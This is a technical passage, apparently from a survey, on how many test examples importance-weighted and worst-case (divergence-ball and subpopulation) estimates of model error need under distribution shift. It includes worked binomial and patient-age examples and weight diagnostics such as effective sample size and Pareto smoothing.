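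Results for bounded losses are more relevant to error rates. Sanz-Alonso and Wang review an upper bound on the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate, which is (1 + chi-square)/n for losses between 0 and 1. They also prove a lower limit, which can be illustrated with a model that is wrong only on records whose weight exceeds half the average squared weight. In the binomial example, those records have 77 or more yeses, and the model's true error rate is 7.6%. By their bound, at least 93% of test sets with 100,000 records would contain no such record and would give an estimate of zero. So a test set much larger than exp(KL) can still underestimate the error rate by several percentage points.

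Sanz-Alonso and Wang also show that when the weights cluster around their average under the target, a sample size well above 1 + chi-square suffices and one well below it fails. This condition is stricter than requiring the log-weights to cluster. It holds in some problems where the target is much narrower than the source, but it fails badly in the binomial example, and they acknowledge that it may fail in high dimensions.

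The variance is also more useful when someone needs a guaranteed accuracy. In the binomial example, the variance bound requires about 280 million records to guarantee an average error below 0.1 for any loss between 0 and 1, while the first half of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem requires about 2.5 trillion. They say their upper bounds may not be tight, because they wanted to locate the threshold and did not try to find the best error bounds.

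Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, attribute the slowness to the term exp(−t/4). Because n = exp(KL + t), this term shrinks only as n^(−1/4), whereas the standard deviation of an average shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the term therefore takes sixteen times as many examples, rather than the four times needed to halve a standard deviation. The other term, which accounts for unusually large log-weights, also has to shrink.

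When the variance is infinite, a finite guarantee is still useful even if it shrinks slowly. Li and colleagues give an example in which the target is a standard normal, the source is a normal with half the variance, and the goal is to estimate the probability that a target value exceeds some z. The chi-square divergence that determines the relative error is infinite, so the variance bound gives no information at any sample size. The KL divergence is finite, and for z = 2 its exponential is about 550.

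### When the error rate is small

An estimate that is off by one percentage point is good enough when the true error rate is 25%, but not when it is 0.1%. For small error rates, an evaluator wants the ratio of the estimate to the truth to be close to 1, and Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of their theorem for this ratio. Let A be the set of examples that the model gets wrong, and let Q_A be the target restricted to A and rescaled to total probability 1. To get a ratio close to 1, about exp(KL_A) examples are necessary and sufficient, where KL_A is the KL divergence of Q_A from the source, again provided that the log-weights of the examples in A cluster together.

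Writing out the definition separates two effects:

exp(KL_A) = (geometric mean of the weights in A, under the target) / (error rate on the target)

With no shift, every weight is 1 and the formula gives one over the error rate. Li and colleagues observe that this is the number of examples needed to expect one mistake. With a shift, the number depends on which examples the model gets wrong. In the binomial example, if a model errs on 1% of target records and its errors are unrelated to the features, the formula gives about 370,000 test examples.

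The running example shows how much the required number of examples depends on which patients the model gets wrong. A model that is wrong on 40% of over-nineties and never on anyone else has a target error rate of 20%, and its errors all have weight 50, so the formula gives 250 examples. A model that is wrong on 10% of younger patients and never on over-nineties has a target error rate of 5%, and its errors all have weight 0.505, so the formula gives 10 examples. The log-weights within each set of errors are equal, so the lack of clustering that made exp(KL) misleading for this example no longer matters. With these numbers of examples, each model would make one mistake on its test set on average, and a precise estimate needs many times more examples.

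Choi and Glynn (2025) reach the same threshold in a different way in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, work that goes back to Choi's 2014 dissertation. They estimate the probability that an average of m independent variables falls in an unlikely range, and let the number of simulations grow exponentially with m. Below the threshold, the simulations reach only part of the range, and the estimate approaches the probability of that part. The estimate is therefore too low, but it rises towards the true value as the number of simulations increases.

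One experiment estimated the probability that an average of standard normal variables exceeds 0.8, using sources shifted by different amounts. For every source, the estimate settled once the number of samples was near the predicted one. With fewer samples, the estimate failed in one of two ways. If the source was shifted too little, no simulation reached 0.8 and the estimate was zero. If it was shifted too far, many simulations exceeded 0.8, but mostly in regions where the target has little probability, so the weights were small and the estimate was positive but too low. This second error is harder to notice than an estimate of zero.

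The KL and variance criteria sometimes give similar answers. Li and colleagues study the probability that a system subject to small random noise crosses a threshold, using a source centred on the most likely crossing. As the noise shrinks, the sample sizes that the two criteria require grow at the same rate. If the boundary of the crossing region is flat, the KL threshold is 2/e (about 74%) of the number of examples at which the estimate's standard deviation equals its mean. For certain curved boundaries, the variance-based number goes to infinity while the KL threshold stays finite.

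### Why a failing estimate can look precise

An evaluator normally judges an estimate by its standard error, calculated from the same test set. For the plain estimate, the measured variance is

(1/n²) × Σ w(zᵢ)² ℓ(zᵢ)² − (estimate)²/n

This calculation uses only the weights of examples in the test set. When the examples with the largest weights are missing, both the loss estimate and its measured variance leave out their contribution.

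In a fairly typical test set of 100 records from the binomial example, the highest number of yeses in any record is 62. The weights add up to about 8, so the always-wrong model's estimated error rate is 8%, with a measured standard error of about 5 percentage points. Its true error rate is 100%, nearly twenty standard errors away. With 1,000 records and a highest number of 66, the estimate is about 31% and the measured standard error is about 14 points. The exact formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 5,300 points for 1,000 records.

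Chatterjee and Diaconis plotted the measured standard deviation and the actual error for this pair of distributions, with the loss set to 1 everywhere and sample sizes from one to a million. The measured standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even where the actual error was large. They could see the error only because they knew the true value was 1. An evaluator could make the same comparison by checking that the weights average 1, but only if the weights are fully normalised rather than known up to a constant.

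Self-normalising can make the false precision worse. The model that is wrong only on records with more than 66 yeses has a true error rate of 78%, but its estimated error rate is 0% in 65% of test sets with 1,000 records. Every observed loss in those test sets is zero, so the measured variance is zero too.

Their Theorem 2.1 shows that this is a general weakness of the measured variance for the plain estimate. For any small tolerance ε, there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the measured variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This size is the same for every source, every target and every loss whose root mean square under the target is at most 1. But some targets are so far from the source that the estimate is still far from the truth at that size. A small measured variance therefore does not prove that the test set was large enough.

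The result matters mainly in principle, because for a tolerance of 0.1 the sample size in the theorem could be as large as 2 × 10^303, and Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether a realistic bound exists. They also have no proof for the self-normalised versions that people usually use, although the example with 66 yeses shows that those can fail too. A good estimate still requires a small measured variance, so a large one indicates a poor estimate.

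The same effect probably explains some numbers in Sanz-Alonso's paper. To illustrate his chi-square condition, he shifted a normal distribution by various amounts and estimated each divergence from 100 million simulated samples. For a shift of 3.5 standard deviations, he lists a necessary sample size of about 10,000. The exact average squared weight is exp(3.5²), or about 209,000, which gives a necessary size of about 170,000. The source values that contribute most to that average lie around seven standard deviations out, and a set of 100 million draws seldom includes any beyond six.

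An estimate can settle as data are added and still be wrong. Choi and Glynn consider the probability that an average of standard normal variables is either above 1 or below −1.2, estimated from a source centred on 1. The estimate quickly becomes accurate for the upper range, then stops improving until the sample is much larger and some simulations reach the lower range. With an average of five variables, the lower range accounts for 22% of the true probability, but only one simulation in about 2.3 million reaches it. With fewer simulations than that, the estimate would most likely settle 22% too low, while its standard error kept shrinking.

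### Three checks on the weights

Chatterjee and Diaconis expect that estimating KL from the weighted test set and comparing n with the exponential of the estimate would fail as a check, for the same reason as the measured variance. The KL estimate also needs the heavy examples and comes out too low without them. They argue more generally that a check is unlikely to work if it depends on the accuracy of an importance-weighted estimate. The following three checks have the same difficulty to varying degrees, but each can detect some failures that the standard error misses.

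The most common is the estimated effective sample size:

estimated effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that it approximates n/(1 + chi-square), with sample averages in place of the true ones. In the binomial test set of 1,000 records described above, it is about 4.6, a clear warning that there are too few examples, even though the measured standard error looked acceptable. It is a poor estimate of n/(1 + chi-square) here, because the true value is 0.0004 and the formula can never give less than 1.

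Sanz-Alonso proposes a KL version for cases where the chi-square divergence is infinite. It divides n by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. On the same test set it gives about 10, so it is less sensitive to the largest weight but leads to the same conclusion.

Both versions fail when the test set contains no heavy examples. If the test set in the running example had only 100 patients, there would be about a 37% chance that none were over ninety. Every weight would then be 0.505, and the estimated effective sample size would be 100, the highest possible, although the test set would have no examples from half of the target. Including one person over ninety would lower the estimate to 4, even though the test set would then provide more information about the target.

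A second check is the largest weight's share of the total weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend averaging this share over many possible test sets, and suggest treating n as large enough once the average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. They argue that when n is below exp(KL), the sum of the weights is usually about as large as its largest term, so the share stays well above zero. They prove this for one broad class of distributions, and also that the share must eventually become small when the estimate is accurate. In the binomial test set of 1,000 records, one record has 41% of the total weight.

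In their plot for the binomial example, the average share reveals the failure at small sample sizes and varies much less than the measured standard deviation. They also tried it on a problem from Donald Knuth, who used importance sampling to study paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never cross themselves. With 1,000 simulated paths, the path with the largest weight held more than 20% of the total weight on average. The share began to get small at around 10,000 paths and was tiny at 100,000. Computing the average requires many test sets, which are easy to generate in a simulation. An evaluator with one fixed test set has only a single value, though random subsets can show how the share behaves at smaller sizes.

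Chatterjee and Diaconis provide their own counterexample. Suppose the source is uniform over a million examples, and the target gives about half of its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. That example has a weight of about 500,000, and every other example has a weight of about one half. A test set of 1,000 misses the important example 99.9% of the time. When it does, the largest weight is 0.1% of the total, well below the suggested threshold, and the estimated effective sample size is 1,000. The test set is also larger than exp(KL), which is only about 500 and is too low a guide here because the log-weights do not cluster. An accurate estimate would need many more than a million examples.

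The third check fits a curve to the largest weights to see how heavy their tail is. Vehtari and colleagues (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, use the generalised Pareto distribution, under which the probability that a weight exceeds a cut-off u by more than y, given that it exceeds u, is

(1 + k × y/σ)^(−1/k)

The scale σ stretches the tail, and the shape k determines how slowly it decays. Both are fitted to the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, or about 95 for a test set of 1,000. *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (2022) explains that this curve is used because the far tail of a distribution approaches its form under weak conditions.

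The shape matters because it determines which averages are finite. The average of the m-th power of the weights is finite if k is below 1/m, as *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes, so a shape above 0.5 implies infinite variance. The thresholds that people use for the fitted value, written k̂, come partly from this fact and partly from experiments:

| Fitted shape k̂ | Usual interpretation |
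|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The ordinary estimate should behave well |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Usable after smoothing the largest weights |
| Above 0.7 | Unreliable, even after smoothing |

The true shape cannot exceed 1, because the weights have a finite average, but the fitted value can. Near the top of the binomial test set of 1,000 records, each additional yes multiplies the weight by 2.33 and roughly halves the number of source records beyond that point, as in a Pareto tail with k of about 1.25. The weights in this example have an upper limit, so their variance is finite and they would pass a strict application of the 0.5 threshold. The tail visible in 1,000 records is still a more useful guide for an evaluator, because the limit is far above any weight the test set will contain.

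Pareto smoothing uses the fitted curve to replace the M largest weights. In the version that *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* sets out, the j-th smallest of these weights becomes

u + (σ/k̂) × [(1 − (j − ½)/M)^(−k̂) − 1]

Suppose M is 95 and the fit gives u = 1, σ = 1 and k̂ = 0.5. Smoothing then sets the largest weight to 26.6 and the second largest to 14.9. If the largest raw weight were 60, smoothing would cut it by more than half. The replaced weights keep their order, and the other weights do not change.

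Smoothing the weights is meant to lower the variance while adding only a small bias. Capping them is meant to do the same, but Vehtari and colleagues designed the smoothing to have less bias than a cap while keeping the variance finite. Some randomness remains because the curve is fitted to a limited number of weights. Vehtari and colleagues advise reporting a warning when k̂ exceeds 0.7.

k̂ can also be compared across versions of a calculation. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) uses importance weights to correct results from a fast, approximate differential equation solver, with a more accurate solver as the reference. It recommends checking that k̂ is below 0.7 and that it converges as the reference solver is made more accurate.

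Neither the fit nor the smoothing can account for a group of examples missing from the test set. In the counterexample with a million possible examples, all the observed weights equal one half, so there is no tail to fit. If those weights varied a little, the fit would describe that variation and k̂ could be low. The method also does not suit a two-valued weight like the one in the running example. In a test set with ten over-nineties, the 95 largest weights would be ten values of 50 and 85 values of 0.505, which do not form a smooth tail.

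All three checks can also give false alarms, because they don't use the losses. For example, the plain estimate is precise for the model that makes no mistakes on over-nineties, despite their large weights. Applying the checks to weight times loss would remove this false alarm, but it would also remove the over-nineties from the check whenever a small sample of them happened to contain no mistakes.

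Groups missing from the test set are easier to find using target examples. An evaluator may have target examples without outcomes, or may have specified the shift and be able to simulate them. If the weights are fully normalised, averaging their logarithms over these examples estimates KL without reweighting. The examples also show which parts of the target the test set is likely to miss. A group that makes up a share s of the target, with weights of about a, should appear about n × s/a times in a test set of n. For the over-nineties in the running example, that is 1,000 × 0.5/50, or ten. For the important example in the counterexample, it is 1,000 × 0.5/500,000, or 0.001, so the evaluator would know that the test set almost certainly misses half of the target.

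This calculation requires reasonable weights where the source has very little data. A classifier trained to tell source from target examples may have no source examples there in its training data, and its odds then depend mostly on how it extrapolates. It might give a group a weight of 200 when the true value is 500,000. The expected count of 2.5 would then be far too high, but still low enough to show that the estimate uses almost no data for half of the target.

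## Worst-case loss within a divergence ball

The estimates so far require a known target distribution. When the target is unknown, an evaluator can estimate the worst-case loss, which is the highest E_Q[ℓ] over all distributions Q whose divergence from the source is at most ρ. These distributions form a divergence ball of radius ρ.

The divergence is usually KL or chi-square. Both are infinite if the target puts probability where the source has none, so every distribution in the ball is a reweighting of the source. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) study how to train models against such shifts. They describe the approach as importance weighting without a known target, and the formulas below show why.

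### The worst weights

Start with KL. For any number λ > 0, give each example a weight that grows exponentially with its loss:

w_λ = exp(λℓ) / E_P[exp(λℓ)]

With λ = 3, for example, an example with loss 1 gets about 20 times the weight of an example with loss 0. Let Q_λ be the distribution with these weights. Writing out the definition of KL gives, for any other distribution Q,

KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) − λ × E_Q[ℓ] + ln E_P[exp(λℓ)]

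The left-hand side is never negative. So for every Q in the ball and every λ,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (ρ + ln E_P[exp(λℓ)]) / λ

The two sides are equal when Q is Q_λ itself and λ is large enough that Q_λ lies exactly on the edge of the ball. A proof in *GAV* (2026) uses the same identity to show that the exponential weights are the worst ones. The worst-case loss is therefore

worst-case loss = minimum over λ > 0 of (ρ + ln E_P[exp(λℓ)]) / λ

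This dual formula replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, trace it to Donsker and Varadhan and use the same weights for the inverse problem of finding the smallest harmful shift. Reinforcement learning uses the lowest expected value over a ball instead, and *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) gives the formula for it, with the signs reversed.

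Putting the observed test set in place of the source turns the formula into a plug-in estimate. At the best λ, as long as the ball is not too large, it equals

Σ exp(λℓ(zᵢ)) ℓ(zᵢ) / Σ exp(λℓ(zᵢ))

This estimate of the worst-case loss is a self-normalised importance-weighted estimate whose weights are computed from the losses themselves. The examples with the highest losses always get the largest weights.

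The ball can be centred on a distribution other than the source. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) applies the KL formula to a sample that already has weights. An evaluator with a rough idea of the target can do the same by multiplying each importance weight by exp(λℓ) to allow for further shifts around that target.

For a chi-square ball the weights grow linearly with the loss. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under the source. Because the weights average 1,

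E_Q[ℓ] − μ = E_P[(w − 1) × (ℓ − μ)] ≤ √E_P[(w − 1)²] × σ ≤ √ρ × σ

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and both become equalities when w = 1 + √ρ × (ℓ − μ)/σ. If the radius is large, that expression is negative for examples with low losses, and a distribution cannot have negative weights. The formula that works at every radius is a special case of one that Duchi and Namkoong derive:

worst-case loss = minimum over η of η + √(1 + ρ) × √E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]

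Here (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. The worst weights are proportional to that excess, so examples with losses below η drop out entirely. (Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of one half in their chi-square divergence, so their radius is half the one used here.)

### Small radii

When the ball is small, the worst-case loss depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the loss. For chi-square it is μ + √ρ × σ, from the inequality above. For KL, approximate ln E_P[exp(λℓ)] by λμ + λ²σ²/2. The quantity to minimise becomes μ + ρ/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2ρ)/σ, and

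worst-case loss ≈ μ + √(2ρ) × σ

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that this formula is exact at every radius when the loss is normally distributed. The worst-case distribution is then the same normal curve shifted up by √(2ρ) standard deviations.

Because of the square root, even a tiny ball allows a noticeable increase. In the running example, the model is wrong on 10.3% of the source. A KL radius of 0.01 nats, the divergence produced by shifting one normal feature by 0.14 standard deviations, allows this error to rise to about 15%. An ordinary test set is enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the loss well, so estimating the worst case at this radius is no harder than usual.

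Duchi and Namkoong warn against confusing this use of a ball with methods that shrink the radius in proportion to 1/n. In those methods the added term is a multiple of σ/√n, so the result is a confidence bound on the average loss under the source and gives no protection against a shift.

At larger radii the estimate depends on the upper tail of the loss. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the KL worst case is finite only if E_P[exp(λℓ)] is finite for some positive λ. For a log-normal loss, the worst case is infinite at every radius above zero. The plug-in estimate is still finite for any test set, so the evaluator could not tell from it that the true value is infinite. Losses between 0 and 1 avoid this problem.

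### A ball of radius ρ reaches events of probability exp(−ρ)

Restricting the source distribution to an event A with probability p gives every example in A weight 1/p and every other example weight zero. The log-weight is ln(1/p) everywhere in A, so the restricted distribution has KL divergence ln(1/p) from the source. A KL ball of radius ρ around the source therefore contains the restriction to any event with probability exp(−ρ) under the source. The worst-case loss in the ball is at least the average loss on any such event.

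Measuring the loss on the event requires test examples from it. The chance that none of n examples comes from the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, or 3 × exp(ρ).

| KL radius ρ | Probability of the event under the source | Examples for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Same divergence as moving one normal feature by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 60 | 2.4 standard deviations |
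| 5 | 0.67% | 445 | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 7 | 0.09% | 3,300 | 3.7 standard deviations |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 66,000 | 4.5 standard deviations |

A shift of only 0.45 standard deviations in each of 100 independent features adds up to a divergence of 10, so a radius of 10 is less extreme than the last column makes it look.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold for a known target, exp(KL), has the same form. Their condition that the log-weights cluster holds exactly here, because all the log-weights are equal.

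A chi-square ball contains less extreme shifts than a KL ball of the same radius. Restricting the source to an event A of probability p gives a chi-square divergence of 1/p − 1, so a ball of radius ρ includes distributions that put all their probability on an event of source probability 1/(1 + ρ). The number of test examples needed therefore grows linearly with the radius instead of exponentially.

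### Why no estimator escapes

No formula can estimate the worst-case loss with less data than the plug-in estimate needs, as a comparison of two models shows. The first model never fails, and the second fails on every example in a set A of probability exp(−ρ) and on no others. The worst-case loss over the KL ball is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

A test set of n examples includes nothing from A with probability (1 − exp(−ρ))ⁿ. Both models then have zero loss on every test example, so any formula that uses only the test results gives the same answer for both. That answer is off by at least one half for the first model if it is one half or more, and by more than one half for the second if it is smaller. An estimator that is right for the first model can therefore be right for the second only when the test set includes an example from A. A test set needs about 3 × exp(ρ) examples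 to have a 95% chance of including one. An estimator that chose its answer partly at random would need almost as many.

This technique, Le Cam's method, reduces estimation to telling two distributions apart. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, uses it to prove general lower bounds, as do Duchi and Namkoong. The argument allows for knowledge from outside the test set. An evaluator with good reason to think the model cannot fail on every input in some rare event can rule out the second model without seeing an example.

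### The plug-in estimate stops at the sample maximum

Sanz-Alonso's argument used the fact that putting all the weight on one of n examples gives a KL divergence of ln n from equal weights. Once the radius ρ is at least ln n, the ball around the test set includes that weighting, and the plug-in estimate is the highest loss in the test set. For 1,000 examples, that radius is 6.9. A smaller radius is enough if several examples tie for the highest loss. With ten failures in 1,000 pass/fail tests, the estimate reaches 100% at a radius of ln(1,000/10), or 4.6.

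Increasing the radius beyond that point does not change the estimate, although the true worst case may keep rising. If the loss is normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 losses is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the plug-in estimate cannot exceed that highest loss. The true worst-case loss is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean at a radius of 6.9 and 4.5 at a radius of 10.

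The plug-in estimate is also too low on average at smaller radii, even though it uses the worst weights for the sample. It therefore tends to make the model look safer than it is. For any fixed λ, the logarithm of a sample average is on average no higher than the logarithm of the true average, and choosing the λ that gives the smallest value on the sample lowers the estimate further.

### Pass/fail losses at a radius of 1

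For a loss of 0 or 1, the worst case depends on the source only through the failure rate p. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) gives a short proof of this known result. For any distribution in the ball, replacing the weights of all the failures by their average, and doing the same for the passes, leaves that distribution's failure rate unchanged. It also cannot increase the divergence, because the divergence is the average of a convex function of the weight.

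That leaves two weights, q/p for failures and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for passes, where q is the failure rate after the shift. The worst case over a KL ball is the largest q for which

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ

For a chi-square ball, the worst case is q = p + √(ρ × p × (1 − p)) until p reaches 1/(1 + ρ), and 100% from there on.

The table uses a KL radius of 1 and a chi-square radius of e − 1 ≈ 1.72. Both worst cases reach 100% once the failure rate is 37%. The chi-square ball lies inside the KL ball because exp(KL) is at most 1 + chi-square.

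| Failure rate on the source | Worst case, KL radius 1 | Worst case, chi-square radius 1.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 49% |
| 1% | 36% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 27% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 4.2% |
| 0.01% | 16% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001% | 9.5% | 0.13% |

A failure rate of 1% can rise to 36% within a KL ball that most people would call modest. Cutting the original failure rate by a factor of ten thousand, to 0.0001%, lowers the worst case only to 9.5%. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the weight, so even an enormous weight on a very rare failure adds little to the divergence.

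If the model passes all 1,000 tests, the plug-in estimate of its worst-case loss is zero. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty, and its worst-case loss is 27%. A single failure would have raised the estimate from zero to 22%, and a second would have added only three percentage points more. The checks on the weights from the previous section do not reveal the problem, because when every loss is zero, every weight is 1 and the estimated effective sample size is the full 1,000.

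An evaluator can get a valid range for the worst-case loss by first computing a confidence interval for the failure rate, p. The worst-case loss never falls as p rises, so the limits of that interval convert directly into limits on the worst-case loss. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, which gives an upper limit of 27% on the worst-case loss at a KL radius of 1. With ten failures, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.48% to 1.83%, and the worst-case loss at the same radius lies between 30% and 42%. This range is narrow enough to be useful because the test set already contains the failures that matter.

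Showing that the worst case is small is much harder. If the model passes every test, ruling out a worst-case loss of 10% at a KL radius of 1 takes about 1.7 million tests. Ruling out 5% takes about 77 billion, and ruling out 1% takes about 2 × 10⁴⁶. For the chi-square ball in the table, ruling out the same three losses takes roughly 570, 2,200 and 52,000 tests. With no shift, it would take 30, 60 and 300.

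### How fast the estimate converges

These differences between KL and chi-square are part of a general pattern. Duchi and Namkoong study the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which limit the average of the weight raised to a power k. Chi-square is the case k = 2, and the family approaches KL as k falls to 1. For a fixed model with bounded losses, they prove that the error of the plug-in estimate shrinks at least as fast as the following rates, apart from logarithmic factors:

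- n^(−1/2) when k is 2 or more
- n^(−(k−1)/k) when k is between 1 and 2

At k = 2, halving the error takes four times as many examples, as it does for an ordinary average. At k = 1.5 it takes eight times as many, and at k = 1.1 about 2,000 times as many. There is also a proof that no estimator can improve on these rates across all sources. The hard cases are losses that are nearly always zero and take their highest value with probability around 1/n, as in the pass/fail example.

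The rates describe how the error scales, but the constants in the guarantee are too large for planning a test. For a chi-square radius of 1, in the convention used here, and losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee's 95% bound on the error with 1,000 examples is about 10, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 at about 20 million examples. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has a worst-case loss of 5.8% at that radius, so if it passed all 1,000 examples, the plug-in estimate would be 0 and off by only 5.8 percentage points.

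The same bound also grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero, although the problem then becomes that of estimating an ordinary average. Aigner-Horev and colleagues remove this defect for pass/fail losses by following how an error in the failure rate carries over to the worst case. For chi-square, an error of Δ in a failure rate of p becomes an error of roughly

Δ + √ρ × (the smaller of √Δ and Δ/√p)

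The second term disappears as ρ goes to zero. It is largest relative to Δ when failures are rare, and is a modest multiple of Δ when they are common.

Their main results concern choosing a classifier from a large class, which is harder than testing one model. For a fixed chi-square radius, they show that the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best worst-case loss grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, whereas Zhou and Liu's 2023 upper bound grew as 1/ε⁴. Their analysis covers every k above 1, but its constants depend on k and it does not extend to KL divergence.

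Li also covers KL, showing that for any divergence that averages a function φ of the weight, the number of examples needed depends on how fast φ(w)/w grows for large weights. This ratio grows in proportion to w for chi-square, but only as ln w for KL. Li's lower and upper bounds for KL both grow exponentially in ρ/ε, the radius divided by the tolerance. The pass/fail numbers follow the same pattern, which is why lowering the limit from 10% to 5% multiplied 1.7 million by about 45,000.

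If φ(w)/w stays bounded, no number of examples is enough for every source. Li lists total variation, Hellinger distance and KL with its arguments reversed among such divergences. Under reversed KL, a ball of radius 0.1 can raise the probability of any event, however rare, to about 9.5%. A failure too rare to appear in any realistic test set would therefore raise the worst-case loss by nearly ten points.

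These limits all describe the least favourable source for a given number of examples. At a fixed failure rate, the error of the KL estimate also eventually shrinks as n^(−1/2). For a failure rate of 1% and a radius of 1, the estimate's standard deviation is about 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 tests and 0.9 points with 10,000. But an evaluator who has seen no failures cannot tell whether the failure rate is zero or a positive number below 3/n.

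### Shifts that nobody expects

A divergence ball contains every shift up to a given size, including shifts that are unlikely to occur in practice. In the running example, the shift towards patients over ninety measures 1.61 nats and raises the model's error rate to 25%. The worst-case error rate over the KL ball of that radius is 87%. In the worst-case distribution, every patient whom the model misdiagnoses has a weight of 8.5 and every other patient has a weight of 0.14, regardless of age. To produce this distribution, a hospital would have to select patients according to whether the model would misdiagnose them.

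Errors in the test labels cause a similar problem. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model appears to fail on 1% of the examples. Its estimated worst-case loss at a KL radius of 1 is then 36%, all of it due to the wrong labels.

Thams and colleagues object that balls around the whole joint distribution of inputs and outcomes may be overly conservative for this kind of reason. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) write in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that researchers choose such sets for mathematical convenience and that the resulting shifts are often hard to interpret. Duchi and Namkoong accept much of this criticism. They call the choice of divergence and radius the most important limitation of their approach and doubt that users could justify a particular divergence. Namkoong and colleagues likewise describe choosing a plausible radius as one of the biggest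 obstacles to using worst-case losses in practice.

The best argument for a divergence ball is that it can cover a shift nobody thought to describe. Duchi and Namkoong tested this in training, with 60,000 images of digits that were nearly all handwritten. The method had no information about which images were typewritten. When 100 images of each digit were typewritten, training against a chi-square ball lowered the error rate on new typewritten digits from 5.1% to 3.8%. For nines, a harder case, the error rate fell from 9.4% to 4.1%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The gains were not consistent across digits, and they suspect this is because the typewritten digits differ from the worst case in the ball.

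That experiment supports using a ball to decide which examples a model should learn from. It gives less support for reporting the worst-case loss as a forecast, because 87% is a poor prediction of what happens when a hospital's patients get older. The 87% is still valid as an upper limit, and a low upper limit would be very reassuring, but the KL calculations show that a test set can rarely establish one. This is partly because the KL ball allows a few examples to have enormous weights. If no weight could exceed 2.7, a failure rate of 0.3% could rise to at most 0.8%, compared with 27% in the KL ball of radius 1.

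## Worst-case loss over subpopulations of a given size

Capping the weights rules out the shifts that make the KL worst case so hard to estimate. If every weight is at most 1/α, the possible target distributions are exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the source. With a cap of 20, for example, the target can be any subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of the source. The worst-subpopulation loss is the highest average loss on any of these targets.

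The two descriptions are equivalent. Suppose Q makes up a share a ≥ α of the source P, and let Q′ be the distribution of the rest of the source. Then P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, so P is never smaller than aQ, and no weight can exceed 1/a, which is at most 1/α. Conversely, if no weight exceeds 1/α, then P − αQ is never negative, and dividing it by 1 − α gives a probability distribution for the rest of the source.

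The worst choice is to give weight 1/α to the share α of examples with the highest losses and weight zero to the rest. For any number η and any allowed weights,

E_Q[ℓ] = η + E_P[w × (ℓ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) × E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]

The two sides are equal for the weights just described when η is the cut-off that separates the worst α of losses from the others. Therefore

worst-subpopulation loss = minimum over η of η + (1/α) × E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]

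The worst-case loss over subpopulations of size α is the average loss in the worst α tail, known in finance as conditional value at risk. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) notes the same equivalence with capped weights.

### The standard error

The plug-in estimate is the average of the highest αn losses in the test set. A small error in the cut-off hardly affects it, because the formula is at its minimum there, so in large samples

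variance ≈ (1/n) × (variance of (ℓ − η)₊) / α²

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the excess (ℓ − η)₊ is at most 1 and is above zero for at most a share α of examples. Its variance is then at most α, which gives

standard error ≤ 1/√(αn)

At α = 5%, 8,000 examples, about 400 of them in the tail, guarantee a standard error of 0.05 or less. For a known target, the variance is at most (1 + chi-square)/n. Capping the weights at 1/α keeps 1 + chi-square at or below 1/α, so the variance is at most 1/(αn). In large samples, the same bound also holds when searching for the worst target.

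For a pass/fail loss, the worst subpopulation includes as many failures as possible. If the failure rate is p, the worst-subpopulation loss is p/α when p is less than α and 1 otherwise. Suppose a model fails 30 of 1,000 tests and α is 5%. The worst 50 examples include all 30 failures, so the estimate is 0.60. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 5.4, and dividing by 50 gives a standard error of about 0.11.

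Passing every test bounds the worst-case loss much more tightly here than it did for a KL ball. If the model passes all 1,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, so its worst-subpopulation loss at α = 5% is at most 6%. The failure rate could rise from 0.3% to 63% within the KL ball that contains all these subpopulations, which has a radius of ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

### Why evaluators restrict the attributes

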